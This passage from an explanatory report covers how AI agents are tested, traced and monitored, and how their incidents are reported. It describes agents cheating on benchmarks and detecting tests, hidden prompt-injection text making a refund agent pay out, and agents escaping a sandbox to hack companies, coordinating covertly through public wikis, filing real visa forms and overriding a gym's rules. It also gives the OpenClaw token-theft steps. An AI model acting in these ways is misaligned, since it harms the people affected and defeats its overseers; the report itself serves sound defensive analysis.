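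Repeated runs also reveal differences that an average hides. Suppose the shop tests two agents by sending each of them ten hostile emails, ten times each. Both agents have an expected payout rate of 10%, but Agent A has a 10% chance of paying out on any email, while Agent B always pays out on one email and never on the other nine.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance of a safe run | 90% | 90% |
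| Chance of a safe run on the worst email | 90% | 0% |
| Expected number of emails resisted in all ten runs | 3.5 | 9 |

If the shop had sent each email only once, it would have learned almost nothing about the difference between the agents. Agent B would have resisted nine of the ten emails. Agent A would also have resisted nine on average, with a 35% chance of resisting all ten.

It isn't obvious which agent is worse. A fraudster who finds the email that beats agent B can use it every day, but the shop can also find and block it. Agent A has no single weak point to fix, and anyone who sends it ten emails has a 65% chance of getting at least one refund. The shop would want to see both lower rows.

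Published results show that an agent's best run can overstate its reliability. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office software, reports that the best runs of Claude Opus and Alibaba's Qwen on an expenses task both scored 0.80, but Qwen could not reproduce its score reliably. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on planning and scheduling problems, an agent based on DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 47 of 107 tasks at least once in three runs, but only 14 in all three.

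Worst-case figures select for bad luck. If agent A's true payout rate is 10% for every email and each email is run ten times, its worst email will show three or more payouts slightly more than half the time. Testers should therefore rerun the worst cases before reporting them.

### Reading the transcripts

People found many of these errors by reading records of what the agent had done. Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend this for every benchmark, with monitoring from outside the agent's environment so that the agent can't alter the record. Reading the records is the most widely useful remedy because a reviewer can catch a leaked answer, a faulty scorer or an agent crashing its own code.

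Reviewing runs is also laborious. CAISI uses language models to flag suspicious runs, which people then confirm. The models worked better when staff told them the intended solution and gave examples of what to flag and ignore. *OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, goes further than most. Its AI reviewers read every run, and people checked each finding. They counted an attempt to cheat only if the agent's commands showed that it intended to.

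Asking an agent whether it cheated is no substitute for an audit. In AISI's tests, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and they often did not mention the cheating in their written reasoning.

Reviewers need a clear rule to judge whether an agent cheated. CAISI originally didn't tell agents on CVE-Bench that they had to use the specified flaw, so it was unclear whether overwhelming the server broke a rule. The new instructions require agents to use that flaw, and any other approach counts as a failure. The clearer rules also reduced false alarms in the review.

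Reading transcripts can't fix everything. Several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI has found its newer models can often tell when someone is testing them and may give the answers evaluators expect. A good score may then show only how an agent behaves when it suspects a test.

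### What applies to the refund agent

None of the ten benchmarks in the BenchJack audit measures resistance to attack or hacking skill. The audit is strong evidence that people build benchmarks carelessly, but it doesn't show how easily an agent could exploit AgentDojo. An agent in a hacking test gains marks by breaking into the scorer, using the skills the test calls for. The refund agent's task is to answer customers, and nothing in that task involves the scorer, so the shop has less reason than AISI to worry about isolation, though it is still good practice. A more likely way to inflate an injection score is for a developer to train on the published attacks.

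Almost all the scoring errors apply to the shop too. Zhu and colleagues advise benchmark designers to check parts of the system that the task shouldn't touch, as well as the parts it should. A scorer that looks only for a $400 payment would miss a $400 voucher or a changed delivery address. Ageing is also a problem, as AgentDojo's 2024 attacks have shown. Run-to-run variation probably matters even more for the shop than for a hacking benchmark, because a fraudster can keep sending emails until the agent fails on one.

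Abdelnabi and colleagues point out that no existing benchmark tests whether an agent is both effective at security work and safe to deploy. This gap wouldn't affect the shop, but it would affect a company that wants an agent to search its own code for flaws. Such an agent has powerful tools and reads files that strangers may have written.

Before relying on any benchmark, the shop could spend an afternoon running two dummy agents through it, one that does nothing and one that pays every refund requested. The first should do badly on usefulness and the second on security. If either scores well on both, the benchmark is broken.

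## Studies of agent records: what telemetry captures

Reviewers could catch cheating agents and faulty scorers because the testers had kept a transcript of every run. The shop needs similar records of the agent now answering its customers, and it has to set up the recording before the conversations take place. What it can learn after a bad refund depends on where in the system it recorded the agent and which details it kept.

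### Where to record an agent

There are five places to put a recorder, and each gives a partial view.

| Layer | What a record there contains | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model input and output | The text the model received and the reply or tool call it generated | Whether the tool ran, and any step that didn't involve the model |
| Agent framework (the scaffolding) | Each step in order, the tool chosen, calls to other agents | What a program does after a tool has started it |
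| Tool server | The request that arrived, the account behind it, the result | Why the agent made the request, and what it did with other tools |
| Operating system | Programs started, files opened, connections made | The purpose of any of it |
| Network | Which outside machines the agent contacted, and when | The content, if it is encrypted, and anything that stays on the machine |

Companies often record the model layer with a gateway, a program that routes requests to models. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, warns that a gateway alone doesn't give a complete trace, because it can't record tools that run locally or calls that bypass it. The warning is more credible because it comes from TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway.

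*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that reads a malicious web page and plants a backdoor in the software it was supposed to tidy up. The framework's log shows a successful call to a tool named "execute script", and the operating system's log shows a process writing to a file. Both entries are accurate, but they would look the same if the agent had done its job.

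The refund agent can't run scripts, so the shop would learn most from the framework's and the payment system's records. An operating-system recorder would mainly show that the agent had connected to the payment provider, which it does all day.

### A shared vocabulary that is still changing

Records from different layers are hard to combine if each layer uses different names for the same things. The OpenTelemetry project therefore publishes conventions for generative AI that specify what to call each operation and which details to attach. OpenTelemetry calls the record of one timed operation a span. A trace is a set of spans, most of which point to the span that started them.

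OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires the span for an agent run to name the operation and the model provider. The span should also include the agent's name, version and conversation ID if they are available, and the document recommends adding token counts and the model that actually answered. Recording the messages themselves is opt-in. OpenTelemetry's conventions for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to tools, let a tool server's spans join the same trace as the agent's.

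In *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* (2026), Groves traces OpenTelemetry's GenAI conventions to a working group that formed in early 2024, after several companies had invented their own field names. He thinks the conventions became good enough to describe agents only with version 1.37, in mid-2025. Datadog (2026) reported that version 1.42 moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 so that they could change faster. Wang found that they were still marked "Development" on 21 August and that the new repository had no official release.

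Adoption is wide but uneven. Groves, an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, ranked the tools that claim to follow the conventions:

- Pydantic AI, AWS Strands and Microsoft's Agent Framework came out best, because they produce the current fields without an add-on.
- Spring AI used the right names but recorded every number as text.
- Langfuse and OpenInference converted the standard fields into their own.

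The ranking is one person's opinion, and Datadog competes with some of these products. It may also be out of date, since Vercel's *@ai-sdk/otel@1.0.0* release notes list a new integration with the conventions, which Groves had found only partly supported. Honeycomb, a monitoring company that receives such telemetry, requires the standard conversation, agent and operation fields to group an agent's spans properly.

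Other formats remain in use. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026) describes vendors' agent-building tools, including Amazon's and LangSmith's, that each have their own published format for traces or messages. Even tools that follow OpenTelemetry may produce different output, because the project said that those already using version 1.36 or earlier should not change their default output yet. Groves points out that a mismatched field name causes no error message. The dashboard shows a zero, so an organisation could believe for months that it was recording something when it wasn't.

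### The trace of a $400 refund

Suppose the kettle email with the hidden line arrives, and the agent pays out $400. The shop's trace, with the standard fields and no message content, might look like this.

| Time | Operation | Details |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Run agent | Agent "refunds", version 3.1, conversation 7714 |
| 09:14:02 | Call model | 1,850 tokens in, 24 out; stopped to use a tool |
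| 09:14:04 | Run tool | "get_next_email", no error |
| 09:14:04 | Call model | 2,210 tokens in, 31 out; stopped to use a tool |
| 09:14:06 | Run tool | "look_up_order", no error |
| 09:14:06 | Call model | 2,390 tokens in, 38 out; stopped to use a tool |
| 09:14:08 | Run tool | "issue_refund", no error |
| 09:14:09 | Call model | 2,450 tokens in, 95 out; finished |

The trace for an honest $38 refund would be almost identical. Its token counts would be slightly lower because the email would be a sentence shorter, but customers' emails vary in length, so nothing in the table would give anyone a reason to investigate.

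If the shop switched on recording of message content, it could read the email, including the white text, and see the model's request for a $400 refund. Some questions would still have no answer.

| Question | Standard fields | With message content | What else would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which tool ran, and when? | Yes | Yes | |
| With what arguments? | Only if the framework adds them | Yes | |
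| What text caused the call? | No | A list of suspects | Rerunning the agent without each suspect |
| Whose authority did the call use? | No | Not reliably | An identifier for each grant of authority |
| Which rule did the system check? | No | No | A record written by the check itself |
| What changed in the outside world? | The tool reported no error | The tool's reply | The payment provider's own records |

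The trace doesn't show which part of the model's input led to the refund. An investigator can test a suspected passage by running the agent repeatedly with and without it. If the agent refunds $400 in 14 of 20 runs with the hidden line and in none of 20 without it, the line almost certainly caused the refund. This test works only if the shop has kept everything the model read, and it takes a lot of work when the cause might be a month-old note in the agent's memory.

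Provenance tracking is meant to record such connections as they arise. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) represents a run as a graph of pieces of text and actions, joined by typed links. It distinguishes text that *influenced* an action from text that *supports* it. The forged line influenced the refund but did not support it, because a customer can't approve their own refund. A system that recorded only influence would list the line as the reason for the payment without showing whether it was a good reason.

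The survey covers 71 works, found by following citations from 15 starting papers. None of the benchmarks in its catalogue tests the whole chain from source to final action. The survey reports this gap only for the works it reached, not for the whole literature, and no second person checked how the works were coded.

**Whose authority the call used.** The payment system would show that the agent's account requested the refund, but not on whose authority, because several people may be using that account. Suppose a manager has told the agent to refund customers up to $500 for a recalled toaster, while a clerk has told it to answer the inbox under the usual $50 rule. Both jobs produce refunds at the same time through the same account.

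Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, prove that ordinary logs can't settle which job a refund belonged to. Let $E$ be the recorded events and $D$ the grants of authority, which they call delegations. The relation $R_{\text{auth}} \subseteq D \times E$ pairs each event with the delegation it ran under. The telemetry consists of

$$(E, R_{\text{causal}}, \text{attr}),$$

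where $R_{\text{causal}}$ records which event led to which, and $\text{attr}$ gives each event's details, such as its time and account. If none of these details encodes the delegation, changing $R_{\text{auth}}$ changes nothing in the log. With two delegations and six events there are $2^6 = 64$ possible assignments, all compatible with the same records unless some outside fact rules them out.

The proof is sound, but its example is flawed. Mishra and Sharad divide six events by trace and then by tool, and present the two divisions as different. They are the same, because every event in trace A uses Google Drive and every event in trace B uses something else. Moving any one event to the other delegation fixes the example.

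Grouping events by trace doesn't always keep the actions under one delegation together. In Mishra and Sharad's simulations, those actions fell into a median of 35 disconnected pieces in one workflow and 55 in another, because agents retried steps and started helpers. In a third workflow there was one piece. They chose the settings to stress the usual methods, so these numbers don't show how often the problem occurs in practice.

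The proposed remedy is a gateway between the agent and its tools that stamps every call with a delegation identifier tied to a logged-in person or service. If the identifier is missing, the gateway records "unknown" instead of leaving a blank. The $400 refund would then carry the clerk's identifier, and the shop could see that the $50 rule applied. The gateway does not determine whether anyone intended the refund, and it does not record calls that bypass it.

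**Which rule the system checked.** *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for groups of agents, notes that a record of a tool call does not necessarily contain the policy decision. Chen and colleagues sketch a log entry that would contain it. The entry links the session, the step in the agent's plan, the tool call and the permission token, and records which version of the policy authorised the call. For the shop, the useful entry would be "refund limit, version 3: $400 requested, no approval found, refused". An entry reading "no rule applied" would also be useful, because it would show that someone had forgotten to connect the check.

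An agent's trace may not show what changed in the outside world. A reply of "no error" means the payment tool accepted the request, but the provider might still hold the payment for review, or pay it twice because the agent resent a request that had timed out. Only the provider's records can show what happened to the payment, and they are much easier to match to the trace if the agent sent a reference number with the request.

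### Recording from the operating system

An agent that can write and run its own programs needs a recorder outside its framework. Zheng and colleagues built AgentSight, which uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the core of the operating system. One probe reads the agent's messages to and from the model as they pass through the encryption library, where they are briefly unencrypted. Another records the programs the agent starts, the files it opens and the connections it makes.

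AgentSight then infers which actions resulted from which message, using three clues: whether the agent started the acting program, directly or through other programs; whether the action came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's reply; and whether a file name, web address or command in the reply reappears in the action. A second language model assesses whether the combined record looks suspicious.

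Zheng and colleagues timed Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on three tasks, with three runs each way.

| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and summarise a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Write code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compile the repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The average slowdown is 2.9%, which is small enough for most uses. But three runs are too few to measure it very precisely, because a model's response time can vary by more than a second. The figures also exclude the price of the second model.

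AgentSight tested detection by asking an agent to download and build a program whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model correctly flagged an attack. The test shows that the method can work, but one attack is too few to measure how often it misses attacks or raises false alarms. The second model also reads the attacker's text, which might hijack it too.

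The underlying technique is no longer experimental. On 30 October 2026, OpenTelemetry (2026) announced version 1.0 of its eBPF tool, which records what Linux programs do as they run, without changes to their source code.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Long traces are tedious to read, so researchers have tested whether language models can find the mistake in them. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected failure logs from 127 systems in which several agents work together. They marked the agent responsible for each failure and the step at which it made the decisive error, then tested three automated methods of identifying both. The best method identified the correct agent 53.5% of the time. The best result for identifying the step was 14.2%, and some methods did worse than chance.

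Those experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tested five newer models and varied what they were allowed to see. Its 312 traces come from artificial workflows in which agents have to update one particular record, such as a customer's order. In 216 of the traces, the researchers made one component pass on a valid reference to the wrong record. The mistake is not visible until several steps later, when another component follows the reference and updates the wrong order. In the shop, this would be like noting down the wrong order number and then refunding the wrong customer without any error message.

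Given the full trace, all five models almost always detected the failure. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also found the step where it began in 97.2% of cases, compared with 33.8% for Qwen 3.7 Max. Zhu and Pu then cut the traces down to fields with direct equivalents in OpenTelemetry's general conventions. The models still detected nearly every failure, but none found the step where it began in more than 0.5% of cases. They nearly always identified the visible symptom, the update to the wrong record, as the origin.

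That result is a reason to be cautious about traces that hold only names, times and outcomes, like the shop's. It doesn't show that OpenTelemetry is useless for diagnosis, because Zhu and Pu were conservative in choosing which fields to keep, and the real conventions can carry full messages if a developer turns them on.

They also removed one kind of information at a time. Without the content of the decision (the reference that the component chose), no model found the origin in any case. The test's design explains part of this result, because the faulty traces come in pairs that become identical once the decision is removed. Even a perfect investigator who gave the same answer to both traces could be right only half the time. The models scored below half because they kept choosing a later step.

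Removing provenance (here, the table linking references to records, plus any retrieved documents) cut accuracy to between 9% and 66%, depending on the model. Removing tool inputs and state changes did not reduce accuracy for four of the five models, and sometimes improved it. More logging therefore does not always help, since detail about the consequences can draw attention away from the cause.

Real failures are much harder, even for strong models that nearly solved the artificial problem. On 218 traces from TraceElephant, a collection of failed runs from three existing agent systems, the same five models found the decisive step in 9.6% to 24.3% of cases with message content, and in none without it. The researchers had shortened long requests to 3,000 characters, which may have removed some clues. These results and the 14.2% from 2025 come from different collections, so the difference between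 them doesn't measure progress.

Sometimes an investigator can't identify the cause from the records, and a good one would say so. Zhu and Pu built pairs of traces that were identical in every visible detail but had different causes. They told the models to answer "insufficient evidence" in such cases. The table gives the share of cases in which each model named a cause anyway, first with that instruction alone and then with an added request to rule out other explanations.

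| Model | Plain instruction | Asked to rule out alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.4% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 38.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 100% | 100% |

With the longer instruction, GPT-5.6 Sol also declined to answer 34% of the cases that did have an answer, up from 24%. A shop that asks a model to investigate a theft should probably ask which log entry supports its explanation over the next most likely one, and treat the explanation as a guess if no entry does.

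An agent's written reasoning can help an investigator but can't be the only record, because it may omit reasons that influenced the agent's actions or include ones that had no effect.

### What keeping records costs

The details that make a trace useful are often ones a company would prefer not to store, such as the addresses, complaints and sometimes card numbers in customers' emails. OpenTelemetry (2026) released a Python package on 23 October that labels message content as sensitive and leaves it out by default. But when Zhu and Pu blanked out the content, the models could hardly ever find the origin of a failure, so for now the setting that protects privacy also makes failures hard to investigate.

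The package can send message content to a separate store, which allows a compromise. The shop could keep the trace without message content for a year where all its engineers can see it, and keep the emails for a few weeks where only two people can. Wang advises companies to decide these things, including what to filter out and where the data may go, before they start recording content.

Logs can also expose secrets. If an agent puts a password or access key in a tool call, a log of the arguments contains it, and anyone who can read the log can use the secret. Filters catch keys in familiar formats but will miss a password that a customer typed in the middle of a sentence.

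Storage is cheap for the refund agent and can be expensive for long tasks, because the model receives the whole history again at every step. If each of $n$ steps adds $m$ tokens and the log stores the full input every time, it ends up with

$$m + 2m + \dots + nm = \frac{m\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens. At 1,000 tokens a step, a five-step refund takes 15,000 tokens, while a 200-step coding task takes about 20 million. Storing each new piece of text once would reduce the coding task to 200,000. Splitting the record into small pieces creates a different difficulty. An earlier version of the conventions made each message a separate event, which according to Greptime (2026) made long conversations painful to search.

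Many companies save money by sampling, for example by keeping every trace that contains an error and 1% of the rest. This works for finding software faults but is bad for detecting fraud. Every step of the $400 theft succeeded, so the shop would have a 99% chance of discarding the trace. It would do better to keep every trace that includes a payment.

Finally, some agents can alter their own records. A coding agent that runs with its user's permissions may be able to edit the log file or stop the program that writes it. The recorder should therefore be somewhere the agent can't change it, as in a benchmark. Mishra and Sharad apply the same principle to individual fields, trusting what the gateway adds and treating any label supplied by the agent as a hint. Tamper-evident logs reveal later edits, but not events that were never logged. An OpenTelemetry post of 10 November notes that an empty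 dashboard can mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. A test refund of one cent every hour would let the shop tell which.

### Logging duties in law

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, as quoted in AgenticRail's *EU AI Act August 2026*, requires that systems the Act classes as high-risk "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. Article 26(6) requires the organisations that use these systems to keep the logs. Under the Act as passed in 2024, they must keep them for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.

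These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them shortly beforehand. The law firm Cooley reports that the amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services;
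- 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that EU safety law already covers.

An agent that answers emails about kettles almost certainly falls into neither group, so Article 12 wouldn't require the shop to log anything. An agent that screens job applicants would probably fall into the earlier group.

The quoted duty is also quite general, with no mention of prompts, delegations or policy decisions, so a trace as bare as the shop's might satisfy it. AgenticRail, a vendor, argues that companies need a signed record written before each action, because a log written afterwards can't show why the system allowed the action. That would be good practice for large payments, but AgenticRail's reading goes well beyond the words it quotes. Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail, but one of them, ISO/IEC 24970 on logging for AI systems, was still a draft in 2025.

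Grepture, another vendor, argues that companies shouldn't wait for the new dates, because they can write most of the required documents in 2027 but can't record in 2027 what their systems did in 2026.

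## Deployed agents and incident reports

A company that deploys an agent can read the agent's traces, but nobody outside the company can. Outsiders learn about agents in real use from product documentation, news stories, developers' disclosures and public lists of software flaws. These sources include some alarming cases, but almost no counts of how many incidents occur overall.

### What developers publish about their agents

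*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 highly agentic, widely used products under six headings: legal matters, technical capabilities, autonomy and control, interaction with the wider ecosystem, evaluation, and safety. The entries draw on public documents and correspondence with the developers. The index covers fewer products in more depth because its researchers expected the most widely deployed agents to have the greatest effect, so new and small products are mostly missing.

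The researchers found no published results from the developer's own safety testing for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about third-party testing for 23. Some of these developers may well test their agents and keep the results private. Safety testing also covers more than security, so even fewer developers could be publishing the results of attack tests.

Even a complete entry describes a product, not what it has done in use. It could record that a shopping agent asks before it buys something, but not how often it has bought the wrong thing. The developers hold records of that kind, and have more than they can read. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress that the leading developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models under test, because there is so much telemetry to sift through (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies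 recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

### OpenAI's nineteen cases

Most of the best-known incidents of 2026 happened while developers were testing agents, before any customer was involved. They still matter here because the agents reached real websites and real data.

In July, an OpenAI agent broke out of a security test, got online and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*. The OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026) records that the agent also got into a customer's account at the cloud company Modal Labs, but not into Modal's core platform. Anthropic then admitted to similar escapes. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that both companies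 later found the incidents had gone further than they first said. The companies put much of the blame on small operational mistakes that left the agents with internet access, and on tasks that were so hard, or even impossible, that the agents cheated.

In another case, OpenAI agents had been using a German wiki as a message board, which OpenAI confirmed only after Reuters reported it. Fortune (2026) adds that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about it for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but the employees had accused executives. It did not say when it had learned of the incident or, as Calcalist noted, why it had waited for the news story before discussing it.

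Outside researchers then went looking for more, using whatever records happened to be public. Fortune (2026) describes what they found:

- The edit history of a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher showed close to 30 edits by agents between May and July, with links to help each other with tasks.
- Text-sharing sites held more than 100 messages in which agents coordinated to solve a task about cancer statistics in Iowa.
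- A public statistics page at Vanderbilt University showed tens of thousands of requests for a single news article. The agents had written their queries for FBI crime data into these requests, along with one user's access key.

The researchers could trace the agents because these sites publish their logs or histories. They would have found no trace of an agent that misused a site with private logs.

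On 16 September, OpenAI published its first six reports under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). All six cases came from training or evaluation. They included attempts to hide mistakes, invented data and actions taken without permission (Hürriyet Daily News, *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*). The framework covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight, and unapproved coordination between AI systems. OpenAI also set up a process for reporting safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

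Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in early October that the company would disclose more incidents but that none would be as severe as those already public (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*). Ten days later, OpenAI disclosed four more, involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them "critical" and had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). That brought the total to 19 cases, most of them from May or June.

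In June, an OpenAI agent got into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not hear about it until September. For at least two months, officials had no reason to search the portal's logs for this agent or to close the gap it had used. The breach's direct effects were minor, but Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes the prime minister as calling the incident "completely unacceptable".

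A delay like this can mean that the developer did not notice the breach, which better monitoring would fix, or that it noticed and waited, which a duty to notify would fix. Readers can't tell which happened from the dates of the breach and the notice alone, so an incident report also needs to include the date the developer found out and identify the record that revealed the breach.

In October, Anthropic disclosed an incident involving a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form during a test. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported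 the episode to the government. If the same thing happened in May and again in August, it seems likely that nobody noticed in May, or that whoever noticed did not fix it.

Documented cases from ordinary use are harder to find. ASD (2026), the Australian government's cyber security agency, summarises a news report of 10 August about an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user in Australia. According to the report, the assistant altered the gym's system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. No attacker was involved. The user got the requested classes, so an automatic check for failed tasks would have missed the incident. The customer who lost a place might have thought the class was full.

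### A flaw in OpenClaw

Public records of software flaws are far more orderly. OpenClaw (previously called Clawdbot and Moltbot) is an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own computers. In January 2026, researchers disclosed a flaw that let an attacker take over the agent if its owner clicked one link. The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-25253 in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue, which most of the software industry uses.

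The owner controls OpenClaw through a page in the web browser. This page connects to a gateway, the program that passes commands to the agent, and proves its right to do so with a stored token (a secret string of characters). GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) explains the attack, which works like this:

1. The attacker sends the owner a link to the control page, with the attacker's own server filled in as the gateway's address.
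2. The owner clicks, and the page connects to that address without checking it or asking.
3. The page sends the stored token, which the attacker's server keeps.
4. The attacker uses the token to connect to the real gateway, loosens the agent's restrictions and runs commands on the owner's computer.

Setting the gateway to accept connections only from the same computer did not help, because the owner's browser was on that computer and opened the connection. The control page was a confused deputy because it had the authority to command the agent but accepted the address from an untrusted source. Since the language model played no part in this, an agent can pass every prompt-injection test and still be easy to take over.

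Snyk's *Credential Exposure Affecting openclaw package* (2026) credits André Baptista and Mav Levin with discovering the flaw and dates its disclosure to 30 January. The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026) reports that OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, released a corrected version the same day, and gives the flaw's severity as 8.8 out of 10 on a standard scale. The official entry, MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), appeared on 1 February and lists every version before the fix as affected. Within three days of the fix, anyone could look up what was wrong, which versions had the flaw and how to remove it, whereas information about the wiki took much longer to become public and there was much less of it.

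The records use different names for the package. MITRE uses its old name, clawdbot, while Snyk uses openclaw, so an administrator who searches for only one name could miss an entry. The records also differ on whether a public exploit existed. According to GCVE (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) noted on 3 February that there was a proof of concept, but Cybersecurity Help's *#VU123334 Information disclosure in OpenClaw* (2026) still listed no public exploit on 27 February. CISA and Cybersecurity Help may have applied different standards, since a proof of concept is not always a usable attack.

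None of these entries gives the number of people who clicked such a link or the number of computers that still run an old version. A vulnerability record is meant to describe a weakness in a product, not to count victims, and the discovery in this case did not require any.

### What counts as a control incident

In October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the White House's new AI task force said that developers must report incidents immediately, and it put an official in charge of designing the reporting process. The following day, the US agencies NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which uses the US government's current term for AI, "super intelligence" (SI). The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little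 supervision, though it may also apply to those that deploy them.

In this guidance, a *control incident* occurs when an agent "takes significant uninstructed actions" that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. The policies may be explicit or implicit, and the actions need not affect anyone outside the organisation. A *near-miss* is an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

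"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to act. According to a footnote, an action caused by prompt injection or by a backdoor planted in the model therefore counts as instructed. Such an attack may still be a cybersecurity incident under NIST's older definition, which covers harm to an information system, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source of the problem. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers without being instructed to.

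Other bodies define incidents differently. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that separates incidents, in which harm has occurred, from hazards, which could plausibly lead to an incident. The OECD's *OpenAI Admits Ongoing Security Risks from Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic AI* (2025) classifies the general vulnerability of AI browsers to prompt injection as a hazard, because nobody had reported a specific harm. The table applies both schemes to the refund agent.

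| What happens in the shop | Key practices | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| A forged email gets the agent to refund $400 | Not a control incident, because an attacker gave the instruction | Incident |
| With no attacker, the agent refunds $400 without approval | Control incident, if $400 is "significant" | Incident |
| With no attacker, the agent requests the $400 and the payment code refuses | Probably a near-miss | Probably a hazard |
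| A researcher shows that the forged email would work, but no one has sent it | Neither | Hazard |

Separating attacks from accidents makes sense because they need different remedies, and because the guidance is mainly about training and evaluation, where outside attackers are seldom the problem. But excluding attacks is awkward for the shop, whose main worry is forged emails. The exclusion is also hard to apply, because to decide between the first two rows, the shop has to know whether a piece of text caused the refund, and an ordinary trace doesn't show that. If the shop kept no message content, it could not tell whether it had suffered a control incident.

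The agencies are not fully consistent in how they define a control incident. In its press release, NSA (2026) describes control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the *user's* intent, whereas the guidance refers to the *operator's* controls and does not require real-world impacts. The gym assistant did what its user wanted but broke the gym's rules, so whether that was a control incident depends on whether the test is the user's intent or the operator's controls.

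### What the guidance asks organisations to keep and report

The guidance contains ten practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The fifth practice is to collect, retain and analyse evidence. The last three are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. NIST's slides from a workshop it held in May, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish reporting from information sharing. Reporting is a formal notice to a designated public authority about a particular event, while information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society.

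Some of the guidance's preparatory advice would have helped in the summer's cases. It advises organisations to route an agent's network access through a monitored gateway, which would have given OpenAI one place to look for visits to strange wikis. It recommends a channel for outsiders to report incidents, which a teacher who finds odd edits on a chemistry wiki could use. Johnson notes that the guidance also warns against relying only on other AI systems to monitor and restrain the models under test, a practice Painter had described as normal.

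For the refund agent, the evidence would be the full trace, including message content, and the payment provider's records. The shop would have to pause scheduled deletion as soon as it suspected a problem, or the email at the centre of the case might be deleted after a few weeks.

There is still no common scale for incident severity, so nobody can compare OpenAI's "critical" with another company's. Under the guidance, each organisation sets its own criteria and scores for incidents and near-misses, and "Incident Severity Scores" remains an area for future work. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announces the report of a May workshop with more than 400 participants, also lists evidence collection and information sharing as unresolved.

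### Why nineteen cases do not give a rate

One well-documented case proves that a failure is possible. After the visa applications, a developer can't assume that an agent will stop when its practice website is down. If the shop tests its agent on a copy of the payment system, it has good reason to make sure the agent can't reach the real one.

How often such things happen is another matter. Suppose a developer makes $N$ runs, and each has a probability $p$ of leading to an incident. The developer notices a share $d$ of the incidents and publishes a share $r$ of those it notices. The expected number of published cases is

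$$R = N \times p \times d \times r.$$

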